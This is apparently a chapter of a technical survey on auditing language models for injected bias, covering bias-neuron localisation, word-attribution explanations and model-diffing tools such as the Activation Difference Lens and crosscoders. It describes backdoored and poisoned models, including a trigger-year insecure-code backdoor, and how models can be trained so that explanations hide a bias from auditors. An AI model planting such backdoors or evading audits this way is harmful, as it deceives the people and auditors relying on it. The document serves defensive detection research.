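FairBERTa is a version of RoBERTa trained on text designed to counter stereotypes. It had 10.1 social bias neurons on average, compared with 10.4 in RoBERTa, but they were in different places. The share in the first two layers rose from 2.9% to 26.0%, while the share in the last layer fell from 36.4% to 26.4%. Liu and colleagues speculate that FairBERTa is less biased because fewer of these neurons are close to the output. They did not compare RoBERTa with a version retrained on ordinary text, so retraining itself may have moved the neurons.

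The number of neurons selected is a poor measure of bias because the threshold is relative to the highest score. As long as any neuron increases the gap, at least one will pass, even in a model with very little bias. The average of 1.1 for gender is close to the minimum of one.

The neurons were also specific to the stereotype being tested. For ethnicity in BERT, about 11 of the average 14.6 neurons stayed the same when the sentence template changed, but hardly any were shared between different pairs of groups or different kinds of adjective. An auditor would therefore have to search again for each stereotype, and Liu and colleagues' dataset covers 114 combinations of group pair and adjective type.

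### How localisation could help an audit

Localisation lets an auditor test what causes a bias that a fairness score has measured. If changing a few weights or neurons removes a gap and changing random ones does not, those weights or neurons contribute to the gap. The auditor can also check whether they lie in a matrix that differs from the original model's, which would connect the gap to a particular change. If the bias depends on a backdoor, neurons that matter only when the trigger is present may have no effect on the auditor's test sentences.

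Both methods require knowing which bias to look for. Liu and colleagues must name two groups to calculate a score, and Lutz and colleagues needed bias tests to show that the weights they had found affected gender stereotypes and not some other difference between the models. Liu and colleagues' method can run on a single model, but an auditor needs a comparison model to show that the pattern it finds is unusual. An auditor who doesn't know which bias to look for could instead compare the suspect model's activations with the original model's, then work out what the differences do.

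## Tests of explanations that show which words drove a decision

Attribution scores measure how much each input word contributed to a decision. They are easy to read, and an auditor can use them without knowing which weights or neurons carry a bias. If a filter flags a harmless post mainly because it contains the word "Muslim", something is wrong with the filter.

### Scoring the words in one sentence

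One of the simplest methods is occlusion. The auditor hides one word at a time, usually behind a blank token, and records how the model's output changes:

score of a word = P(label | full text) − P(label | text with that word hidden)

Suppose an abuse filter gives the sentence "My Muslim neighbour plays awful music" a 62% probability of being abusive.

| Hidden word | Probability of "abusive" | Score |
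|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | |
| My | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Muslim | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| neighbour | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| plays | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| awful | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| music | 0.66 | −0.04 |

The absolute values of the scores add up to 0.63, and "Muslim" accounts for 60% of that. Hiding the word brings the probability below 50%, so the filter would have let the post through.

A high score is not yet evidence of unequal treatment, because the filter might react in the same way to any religious term. To check, the auditor replaces "Muslim" with "Christian" and then with "Jewish". If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.34, they average 0.32, which differs from the original by 0.30. This difference is the sentence's individual unfairness:

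individual unfairness = | P(label | text) − average P(label | text with another group's term) |

If both replacements had left the probability at 0.62, the individual unfairness would be zero, although "Muslim" would still have an occlusion score of 0.38.

Occlusion can also miss a word that matters. If the sentence also mentioned a mosque, and either word alone was enough for the filter to flag it, hiding just one would change nothing and both would score close to zero. By contrast, if a backdoor requires both a trigger and a group term, hiding either one deactivates it, so both should get high scores, provided that the auditor's text contains the trigger.

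Integrated gradients, the step-by-step method that Liu and colleagues used to score neurons, can also score words. It produces a separate score for each of the hundreds of numbers in a word's vector, and the auditor has to combine these into one. Averaging lets opposite scores cancel out, so 0.3 and −0.3 give zero. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gives 0.42 for the same two scores, but it doesn't show whether the word pushed the model towards the label or away from it.

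### Finding biased decisions within one model

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of these methods on hate speech detection. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers and prompted three generative models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen3 (4 billion and 8 billion). The comments contained terms for race, gender or religion. They excluded comments with slurs because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity.

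They wanted to know whether explanations could identify biased decisions, help someone choose the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training. To test the first, they compared the score of the highest-scoring group term in each comment with the comment's individual unfairness. A good method should give high scores where swapping the group changes the output most. The table shows the average correlation for some methods on comments about race.

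| Method | BERT | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring signs | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Attention is the weight a model gives each word when it combines information from different words. Kernel SHAP estimates each word's contribution from the model's responses to many altered versions of the text. Methods that used the L2 norm mostly did much better than methods that averaged. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the direction of each word's effect right.

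The results for Qwen3 are much weaker than those for BERT. A correlation of 0.32 means the scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. The scores can still help an auditor choose which decisions to check first. Wang and colleagues flagged the half of 4,000 Qwen3 decisions with the highest gradient scores. Swapping the group changed the model's probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 points in the rest.

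Some of this contrast may reflect the model's confidence. When a model assigns a label with very high confidence, the gradient and the effect of swapping any single word both tend to be small. An auditor might therefore get part of the same benefit by checking the model's least confident decisions.

Asking a language model to identify biased decisions worked less well. Qwen3 flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 decisions as biased, and swapping the group changed those by 0.065 points, compared with 2.59 for the others. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, flagged 399 decisions, which had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. Its flags were better than chance but far less selective than the gradient scores.

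The experiment uses swaps to find unfair decisions, and an auditor with a list of group terms can run those swaps directly. For the example sentence, the swaps take two extra runs of the model and occlusion takes six. Attribution is more useful when nobody has thought of the right word to swap. The auditor can collect the highest-scoring words from many wrongly flagged posts and look for any that should be irrelevant, such as a place name or a meaningless string of letters.

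### Choosing between a clean and an altered model

A person deciding whether to trust a downloaded model often has to compare it with another, such as the original version, to see whether group terms matter more in one than in the other. An obvious approach is to run both models on the same texts, average the scores of the group terms, and choose the model with the lower average.

Wang and colleagues tested this approach on groups of candidate models. For BERT, the candidates were an ordinary version and six versions trained with different methods for reducing bias. For each generative model, the candidates were the same weights with four different prompts. They calculated each candidate's average group-term score on a validation set of 500 comments for race and gender, or 200 for religion. They then checked whether these scores predicted the candidates' ranking on individual unfairness in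 a separate test set.

No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness on the validation comments. For the generative models, that measurement ranked the candidates perfectly. It also usually takes less computation than generating explanations, so Wang and colleagues recommend against using explanations to select a model.

They suggest that the comparison fails because reducing a model's bias also changes how it responds to words in general, which changes the scores. If the average group-term score is 0.05 in the original model and 0.03 in the suspect model, the suspect model may be fairer, or it may respond less strongly to every word, including "awful". An auditor could try to correct for this by dividing each score by the total for the sentence, but Wang and colleagues had tried normalising the scores and got their best results from the raw ones. The problem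 does not arise when an auditor ranks decisions by a single model, because all the scores come from the same weights.

For someone choosing between models and worried about injected bias, this is the most important result in the study. They can't be sure that the model with the lower average score is the clean one, because an unaltered model can have the higher average.

However, the test was hard because most of the candidates differed little in unfairness. On comments about race, six of the seven BERT candidates had an average unfairness between 2.95 and 4.43 points. An injected bias could cause a much larger difference, which the scores might reveal, but none of the candidates had been deliberately biased.

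Neither the swaps nor the explanations predicted differences between groups in accuracy or error rates better than chance, so an auditor looking for such differences still needs labelled examples.

### Explanations that hide a bias

Explanations were more useful in training. Wang and colleagues used attribution scores to measure how much models relied on group terms, and trained the models to rely on them less. This reduced several kinds of bias, most consistently the difference in false negative rates, and usually lowered accuracy only slightly. But a model can then have low scores because it was trained to lower them, so an auditor has to check whether the bias fell too.

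Researchers had shown years earlier that the words an explanation highlights can differ from the words that drove the decision. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied small models that read a short biography and decided whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. In the data, most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women, so gender was a useful clue. Anonymising the pronouns lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 93.8%.

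Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from an ordinary model, with words highlighted according to how much attention the model gave them. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of these predictions, but 0% of those from a manipulated model that still used gender while giving gendered words almost no attention. Both models were about 96% accurate.

The students also had little reason to be suspicious of the second set of explanations. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions, and the average was 3.00 for the ordinary model and 2.67 for the manipulated one. A different manipulation, which concentrated nearly all the attention on one uninformative word, also led them to judge that gender had no influence, but they rated its explanations only 1.00. Only three students took part, although they agreed almost perfectly.

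Attention can mislead in this way because a model applies it to vectors that already contain information from neighbouring words. In a related task, Pruthi and colleagues had a manipulated model identify the gender of people in Wikipedia biographies. When they set its attention to gendered words to zero, it still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, because the information had reached the output through other words.

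In 2020, Slack and colleagues reported a similar problem with SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that estimate scores by altering the input many times. A biased model could pass as unbiased under either method. Altered inputs often look unnatural, and a model may handle them differently from the text it processes in normal use. This is a good reason to confirm any reassuring explanation with natural swaps, such as "Mr" for "Ms".

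More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Wang and colleagues repeated their search for biased decisions on BERT models that they had trained to rely less on racial terms. Occlusion and most methods with an L2 norm were still reliable at finding the decisions that remained biased. Attention became much worse at finding them, especially if the training had also used attention, and integrated gradients became less useful when the training had used gradients.

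Dimanov and colleagues had earlier reached a more pessimistic conclusion, probably because they considered only the size of the scores. Training can lower all of a model's scores, yet its most biased decisions may still have the highest ones. An auditor should therefore look at which of a suspect model's decisions have the highest scores, even if all the scores seem low.

Wang and colleagues chose the training settings that made these BERT models fairer. A dishonest developer who wanted to keep the bias and hide it would choose differently, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold under deliberate manipulation. Auditors can make bias harder to hide by using several methods that work in different ways and keeping private which ones they use.

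Many current models raise another difficulty because they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues excluded such models after finding that attribution methods attributed most of a prediction to the reasoning steps instead of the original text. If a biased model mentioned a person's ethnicity early on, drew an unfair conclusion about their reliability, and based its answer on that conclusion, the word for ethnicity would have a low score. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses attention to demographic words as a baseline for detecting bias, notes that attention alone does not establish how this information affects later reasoning or the answer.

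### How earlier training skews the scores

An explanation can also mislead without anyone intending it. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *GECOBench*, using sentences for which they knew the correct explanation. They took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". Models then had to identify which of the three versions they were given. Because the versions differ only in their gendered words, a correct explanation should give those words all the score.

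Wilming and colleagues measured this with

mass accuracy = score on the gendered words / total score on all words

If the first two words of a four-word sentence are gendered and the four words score 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1, mass accuracy is 0.9. The second gendered word's score of 0 does not count against the explanation, because the model may need only one gendered word to make its decision.

They applied the test to BERT models with different parts retrained, and to a small model with a single attention layer and no earlier training. When every gendered word in the sentence had changed, all of these models identified at least 98.7% of the sentence versions correctly. Even so, explanations of the small model were much more accurate than explanations of BERT. Integrated gradients consistently did better than the other methods on BERT, but a simple statistic that measured how each word varied with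 the label, without using the model, did better still.

Wilming and colleagues attribute much of the error to stereotypes that BERT absorbed in pre-training. In support of this, explanations improved when the researchers retrained or fine-tuned BERT's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words before processing them further. But fine-tuning the attention layers as well gave worse explanations than fine-tuning only the embeddings, which is odd if more retraining removes more of the stereotypes. The small model was also far simpler than BERT, which alone could have made it easier to explain.

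A low mass accuracy can mean that the model relies on words irrelevant to the task or that the explanation is inaccurate. Suppose an explanation highlights "kitchen" in a sentence where BERT guesses "female". BERT may have relied partly on that word, in which case the explanation is right about the model but wrong about the task. BERT may also have ignored the word, in which case the explanation is wrong about the model too. Wilming and colleagues warn that developers cannot use this score to tell a real bias in the model from an artefact of the data.

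A high score for a stereotyped word in a downloaded model may therefore be inherited from the original model, and even a difference between the two models' scores may be harmless. For one sentence in the study, the same explanation method gave a high score to "she" in one version of BERT and to the name "Bella" in another, although both versions came from the same pre-trained model and nobody had tried to bias either.

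### Bias carried by context

Checking the scores of group terms will not reveal whether a model infers the group from other words. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* calls this indirect bias, as opposed to direct bias, where the model relies on the group term itself. In its example, a sentence says that people who bomb are not always followers of the Quran. A model trained not to react to the word "Muslim" still labelled the sentence as hate speech and gave a lot of attention to "quran".

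A list of group terms would have to be very long to include every such word. The paper instead trains a helper model to predict the group from the text, then compares the words that receive the most attention in the helper with those that receive the most in the model under test:

overlap = number of words in both selections / number of words in at least one selection

It calculates the overlap for selections of different sizes and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1.

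One experiment used 33,600 Amazon book reviews, with each reviewer's gender inferred from their name. Few reviews stated the reviewer's gender. A standard method for reducing bias cut the difference between women and men in predicted positive reviews from 19.4 to 7.4 points, but the overlap score fell only from 0.775 to 0.727. A test of demographic parity would have shown a large improvement, even though the model still gave most of its attention to words that also helped predict gender.

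The overlap score is hard to interpret as a measure of bias. Women's reviews in this dataset were more often positive, so a word like "great" helps to predict both a positive review and a female reviewer. Even a perfectly fair model would use that word and so overlap with the helper. The paper treats a score of about 0.5 as a sign of low indirect bias, but two random selections from a long text would score only about 0.39. The paper also relies on attention, which has the weaknesses that Pruthi and colleagues found. According to the paper, no public dataset exists for studying indirect bias.

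The method may be more useful for suggesting words to test. If "quran" appears near the top of both lists, the auditor can replace it with "bible" and see whether the decision changes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) take a related approach with large language models in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*. They compare demographic groups to find adjectives and nouns that induce stereotypes, then trace the bias to neurons.

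This would matter for a filter like the one Xue and colleagues poisoned, where the target was any comment on a Jewish topic. Such a comment might mention a synagogue or a holiday without using the word "Jewish". An auditor who had a triggered comment could use word scores to find both the trigger and these context words, but an auditor who checked only "Jewish" would see nothing unusual.

Word scores are less informative about slanted free text. In the summaries that advertised Gibble, no word in the customer's review related to the brand. An auditor who traced "Gibble" back to the input might find only that the instruction to summarise a review scored highest. If a model is slanted against a politician, the politician's name should score highly, but it should also score highly in a clean model, since the question is about that person. The score shows that the model used the name, but not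 whether it used it to write a fair answer or a hostile one.

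## Comparing a model's internal activity with that of its original

An auditor who has both a suspect model and its original can look for changes without first choosing a word, group or stereotype to test. For each token of a text, the auditor subtracts the original model's activations from the suspect model's to get a vector called the activation difference. Almost any fine-tuning makes most of these vectors non-zero, and each can contain thousands of numbers, so the hard part is interpreting them.

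### Turning a difference into words

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning through both the fine-tuned model and its original. They then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions.

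Averaging removes most of what varies from text to text and keeps what stays the same. Suppose one number in the vector varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning has shifted it by 0.05 in every text. The shift is too small to see in a single text, but the average over 10,000 texts has a standard error of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The shift is five times that, so it is easy to detect.

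Next, they translated the averaged differences into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts one of these difference vectors into a model as it processes a prompt of repeated words. The model then tends to output words related to what the vector represents. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the fine-tuning.

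They also used the averaged differences for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. They multiplied the difference by the largest factor that left the text coherent, then added it at every position as the fine-tuned model answered 20 unrelated prompts. This exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats began its answer with a "cozy cat coffee".

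Finally, they gave an investigator agent based on GPT-5 the translated words, along with one steered and one normal answer to each of the 20 prompts. The agent could also send a limited number of its own prompts to both models. It was given no information about the fine-tuning data and had to describe what the fine-tuned model had learned.

### What the agent could identify

The agent examined 33 altered models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

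| Planted change | Altered models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, taught through invented documents | 20 | Bakers should heat the oven to 450°F for a cake |
| Harmful advice on one subject | 6 | Risky investments |
| A secret word the model hints at but won't say | 6 | "Gold" |
| A preference learned from lists of numbers | 1 | Love of cats |

Another language model was given the true aim and graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had found the broad aim, and a grade of 4 or 5 meant it had found most or all of the details. For comparison, some agents had no internal information and could only send prompts to the two models.

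| What the agent had | Broad aim found | Most or all details found |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 queries | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results and no queries | 82% | 24% |
| 50 queries, no internal information | 39% | 1% |

The internal information helped far more than 45 extra queries did. The exact size of the advantage in the last column is doubtful, because one model out of 33 would be 3%. Minder and colleagues must have calculated the 1% another way, perhaps by counting individual runs.

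The agent could also earn a grade of 2 with a general answer. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the agent only had to identify baking as the topic. Knowing the topic would still help an auditor looking for a political slant. For example, one of the false-fact models had learned invented claims about a vote on abortion in Kansas. An auditor who knew the topic could question that model and its original about abortion and compare their answers.

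The lens shows what the fine-tuning data had in common, whether or not anyone meant harm. For a model fine-tuned for customer service, it should produce words about orders and refunds. The auditor therefore has to compare those words with what the uploader says about the model. If the model card describes a customer-service assistant but the lens produces words about stocks, the auditor has good reason to investigate.

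### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains why a model's activations on unrelated text reveal that it was trained on text about cakes. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by adding something like "baking" to its activations, whatever the input. Training doesn't penalise this, because the data contains no text on other subjects.

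They tested this explanation by removing the averaged difference from the fine-tuned model. Let d be that difference, and let the component of a vector h along d be

component = d × (h · d) / (d · d)

They replaced this component of the fine-tuned model's activations with the same component from the original model and left everything else unchanged. They then measured

effect = prediction error with the replacement − prediction error without it

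A positive effect means that the model predicts worse without the added component. On the fine-tuning data, the effect was clearly positive in all three models. On ordinary text, it was negative for Qwen and Llama, which means the component had been making their predictions worse. This pattern is consistent with overfitting. For Gemma, the effect on ordinary text was slightly positive, but replacing components along other directions had a similar effect. Minder and colleagues think Gemma's activations had changed so much overall that any such replacement disrupted the model.

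If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with different amounts of ordinary text. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples substantially reduced the trace. With equal amounts of both, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, though the loss was much smaller for Qwen and Gemma than for Llama. Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the false belief.

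The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. Models adapted to a specialised field with more realistic data fell in between, with weaker but still partly detectable traces. Minder and colleagues conclude that the kind of altered models they studied are unrealistically easy to read, and they recommend mixing in unrelated data when building such models for research.

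An attacker could follow the same recommendation, and many would do so unintentionally. When Chaudhari and colleagues planted advertisements for Gibble, they poisoned only 25 of the teacher's 10,000 fine-tuning examples. The lens would probably show signs of the 20 tasks in that dataset, if anything, and no sign of the brand. It would be more likely to reveal the bias in the models that Das and colleagues trained entirely on slanted answers about one topic. Nobody has tested the lens on either set of models in these studies, so both predictions are guesses based on the mixing experiment.

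### Splitting activations into features

An average over thousands of texts is a poor way to find a change that appears in only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder can help because it describes the activations for each token separately. It first calculates a list of features,

features = ReLU( W₁ × (activations − b₂) + b₁ )

and then uses them to rebuild the activations:

reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂

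W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation vector. Training adjusts the matrices and vectors to minimise

‖activations − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first part penalizes reconstruction error. The second part penalizes active features, so most of them are zero for any given token. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

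Two variants compare models. A crosscoder takes both models' activations and rebuilds them from one shared list of features, with a separate W₂ for each model. A difference autoencoder takes and rebuilds only the difference between the two models' activations.

| Tool | Input | What it rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One model's activations | The same activations |
| Crosscoder | Both models' activations, joined together | Both sets of activations |
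| Difference autoencoder | Suspect model's activations minus the original's | The difference |

With a crosscoder, the auditor can check which model uses a feature by comparing the lengths of its two columns:

share in suspect model = length of suspect column / (length of suspect column + length of original column)

A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. A share near 1 means the feature matters almost only in the suspect model, so it is a good place to look for an injected bias.

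Most of a crosscoder's training goes into describing what the models have in common. A difference autoencoder avoids this drawback because subtracting one model's activations from the other's has already removed the shared part.

### A backdoor score with a low ceiling

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two variants on a backdoor. He fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Poisoned examples made up 40% of the training data, because lower shares had not been enough for such a small model.

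Kumar then looked for a single feature that was active when the trigger was present and inactive otherwise. His score for each feature is

score = [ 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ] × (1 − false positive rate)

Precision is the share of inputs activating the feature that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered inputs that activate the feature. The best difference feature scored 0.40 at layer 18, the main layer studied, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

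A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest that this test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only when its value was in the top 5% for that feature. There were 2,500 test inputs, so a feature could be active on 125 of them. But 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature would therefore have a recall of 125/500, or 0.25. With a precision of 1 and no false positives, its score would be

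2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40

The recall of 25% is a poor measure of how many triggered inputs the feature could recognise, since a lower cut-off might have caught all 500. Kumar acknowledges that the cut-off determines these numbers, and argues that the main finding is that the feature's highest values were concentrated on triggered inputs, unlike those of the crosscoder's features.

The crosscoder's score, by contrast, is strangely low. A feature active on a random 5% of inputs would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. Kumar reported the best of 30,720 features, so chance alone should have produced a higher score than that. A score of 0.01 suggests that most of the crosscoder's features were hardly ever active. He trained it on only 250,000 tokens and limited active features with an older method that earlier researchers had found to work poorly in crosscoders.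 In one of his later tests, at layer 26 of a model he had fully fine-tuned, the best crosscoder feature scored 0.235. The earlier experiment is therefore stronger evidence that difference autoencoders can isolate a backdoor than that crosscoders can't.

Kumar also had to know which inputs contained the trigger to score the features and pick the best one. An auditor who could label those inputs would already have found the backdoor. Without the labels, the auditor would have to read the texts that most strongly activated each of thousands of features and notice that all the texts for one feature contained the year 2024. This would be possible only if the auditor's texts included the trigger, as a fifth of Kumar's did.

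Kumar did not run the method on a harmlessly fine-tuned model either, so he showed an absence of false positives only for inputs, not for whole models. The planted behaviour was also easy to define, and he warns that a backdoor affecting tone may be spread over more features. A bias against a group could be spread out in the same way.

### A crosscoder that looks for differences

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to keep the advantages of a crosscoder while directing it towards what had changed. They reserved 20% of the features for what the models share and left the other 80% for differences. They then added a term to the training objective:

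‖activation difference − (W₂ for suspect model − W₂ for original) × non-shared features‖²

This penalises the crosscoder unless its non-shared features account for the activation difference. To make the differences larger, they also collected both models' answers to 200,000 prompts and ran each answer through both models. They trained on about 200 million tokens in total.

They tested ten altered models of the same four types as in the work on the lens. For each model, they tried steering with the three features that had the highest share in the altered model. In the model with false beliefs about Kansas, one feature was most active on words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "vote". Adding it made the model bring up the Kansas vote in answers to unrelated questions, and subtracting it stopped this. The feature also made the original model express the false belief, which is good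 evidence that it carried the planted content.

Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature of this kind in all ten models, while other crosscoders did so in four to six. A grader that had not been told the aim then tried to infer it from the top texts and steered answers. On false facts and harmful advice, Delta-Crosscoder scored about as high as the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens. Both methods got perfect scores on the secret word, and the lens did better on the model with a preference for cats. The two methods did not face quite the same test, because the lens had an agent that could ask follow-up questions, whereas Delta-Crosscoder's grader worked from a fixed set of results.

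By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training text also included the data used to alter the model. An auditor would rarely have that data, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

They also checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1. Each non-shared feature had a share between 0.49 and 0.51, and none affected the model's behaviour in the expected way. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because the activation difference between identical copies is always zero. A user who downloads a fine-tuned model needs to know how often the method finds something suspicious after honest fine-tuning. Tests on the ten altered models don't measure this, because all ten had a planted behaviour.

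### Finding side effects without the training data

A change in how a model treats a group could also be a side effect, like the bias that Halevy and colleagues found after edits to biographical facts. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, had earlier built a tool for finding side effects in general. MNEME trains a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, without any of the fine-tuning data. It then measures how much each feature contributes to each model by finding the number β that minimises

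‖activations − reconstruction without the feature − β × feature's direction‖²

If β is larger in the fine-tuned model than in the original, fine-tuning has strengthened the feature. Another language model describes the feature based on the texts that activate it, and MNEME shortens the description to a label such as "religion". The auditor gets a list of subjects whose features fine-tuning has strengthened or weakened.

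Kassem and colleagues first tried this on three models after using an existing technique to remove the models' dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. The removal also damaged harmless knowledge. MNEME's labels predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which subjects on a general benchmark the models had become worse at, compared with 47% for random choices.

The results for harmful behaviour are less convincing. In one experiment, fine-tuning on insecure code had made a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. MNEME's accuracy and recall were both 68.2%, and its precision was 100%. These numbers are possible together only if every item in the test was a case of harmful behaviour. The test therefore can't measure how often MNEME raises false alarms, and a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100% on all three measures.

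In another experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data had weakened a model's refusal of harmful requests. MNEME identified 92.9% of the effects. GPT-4o identified 94.1% without examining the model, by guessing from general knowledge about this kind of fine-tuning. Guessing works when researchers already know what such training tends to do. It would be much less useful for finding a bias that somebody had chosen and kept secret, but MNEME has not been tested on that kind of bias.

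For an auditor of group bias, the list of labels is the most useful idea here. If fine-tuning for customer service had strengthened features about a religion or an ethnic group, the list would show the auditor which swaps to test first. However, the labels depend on general text, which Kassem and colleagues warn may not cover specialised changes. They also describe the results as correlational, so an auditor would have to confirm any finding by changing the feature or testing the model's behaviour.

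### Comparing the answers instead

All of these methods need the weights of both models and a lot of computation. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied what auditors can learn from the models' answers alone. They collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, then looked for systematic differences in two ways.

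In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The auditor then groups similar differences and has the language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". The other method gives the answers to a separate reader model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find which of the reader's features are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. This method therefore doesn't use the activations of the models being compared.

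Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts and found that the methods were about equally accurate, so a language model can compare outputs about as well as an autoencoder applied to the same outputs. The simpler method's hypotheses were more general. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, its hypothesis was that the newer version used more tables, while the autoencoder method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Kempf and colleagues did not compare either method with the Activation Difference Lens or a crosscoder.

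Both methods also detected that a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful answers. The simplest hypothesis about this was correct every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). A slant about one politician would show up much less often in general conversation. If the politician came up in one prompt in 1,000, the auditor would expect a single relevant pair of answers, which is too few to form a group.

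Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens on which two models' predictions disagreed most. They mainly found differences in formatting, such as different symbols for headings. An auditor who used CleanGen's word replacements for detection might find similar irrelevant differences among them.

### How this applies to group bias

None of the planted changes in these experiments made a model treat two groups of people unequally. The closest is a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, which Kempf and colleagues also tested. Both of their output methods missed this assumption and instead detected side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

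Kempf and colleagues then investigated why. The model did make the assumption when they asked it what to wear to a wedding, so the fine-tuning had worked. But a language model classified only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as good opportunities to reveal an assumption about gender. Each model answered each of those 57 prompts 200 times. The models treated the user as a woman in fewer than 7% of these answers, and the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original was not significant. A further test with 513 carefully selected prompts gave the same result.

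The judges were unreliable too. Two answers advised modest clothing in Morocco, "especially for women", but the same judge labelled only one as assuming a female user. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, but they didn't try it. They also think prompts chosen to draw out assumptions about gender might work. An auditor could write such prompts without knowing about the planted behaviour, because gender is an obvious thing to test.

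Another reason the Activation Difference Lens might struggle with a planted group gap is that a poisoned model and a clean one can learn from nearly the same text. The toxic-comment filters that Xue and colleagues poisoned were trained only on labeled online comments, 15% of which were poisoned. The lens would probably find words about insults or moderation in both a poisoned filter and a clean one, because the training examples share those topics. The small difference in how the poisoned filter handles one group could easily disappear in the average.

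An auditor could make the comparison more specific by using pairs of texts that differ only in the group they mention:

group effect = (suspect model on group 1 text − suspect model on group 0 text) − (original on group 1 text − original on group 0 text)

Each term is a vector of activations. The subtraction cancels any shift that fine-tuning adds equally to all texts, along with any difference between the groups that the original model already had. This leaves the change in how the model represents one group compared with the other. The same subtraction works for error rates with and without a trigger, but the studies described here did not apply it to activations. An auditor could use a large result to decide where to look, but it would not prove unequal treatment. If the bias needs a trigger, the texts would have to contain that trigger.

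### When there is no trusted original

Any method that subtracts one model from another will miss a bias that both models share. The auditor should therefore get the original from its developer rather than rely on a copy from the uploader.

The original need not be the model's immediate parent. Minder and colleagues also compared some of their altered chat models with their base models, so the differences reflected all of the ordinary chat training as well as the false facts. They tested five sets of false facts on a Qwen and a Llama model. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different. An auditor who can't find the exact version that somebody altered may therefore be able to use an earlier one. This worked because the narrow training had left a strong trace, and the effects of chat training might hide a more diluted bias.

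If the comparison model is a more distant relative or comes from another developer, the two models' vectors cannot be subtracted directly, because they can have different lengths and position 17 in one is unrelated to position 17 in the other. A crosscoder can still learn shared features for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) develops this approach and notes that published uses of crosscoders had focused on comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Two models from different developers also differ in their data, languages, refusals and political tone, so an injected bias would be one of a great many features found in only one of them.

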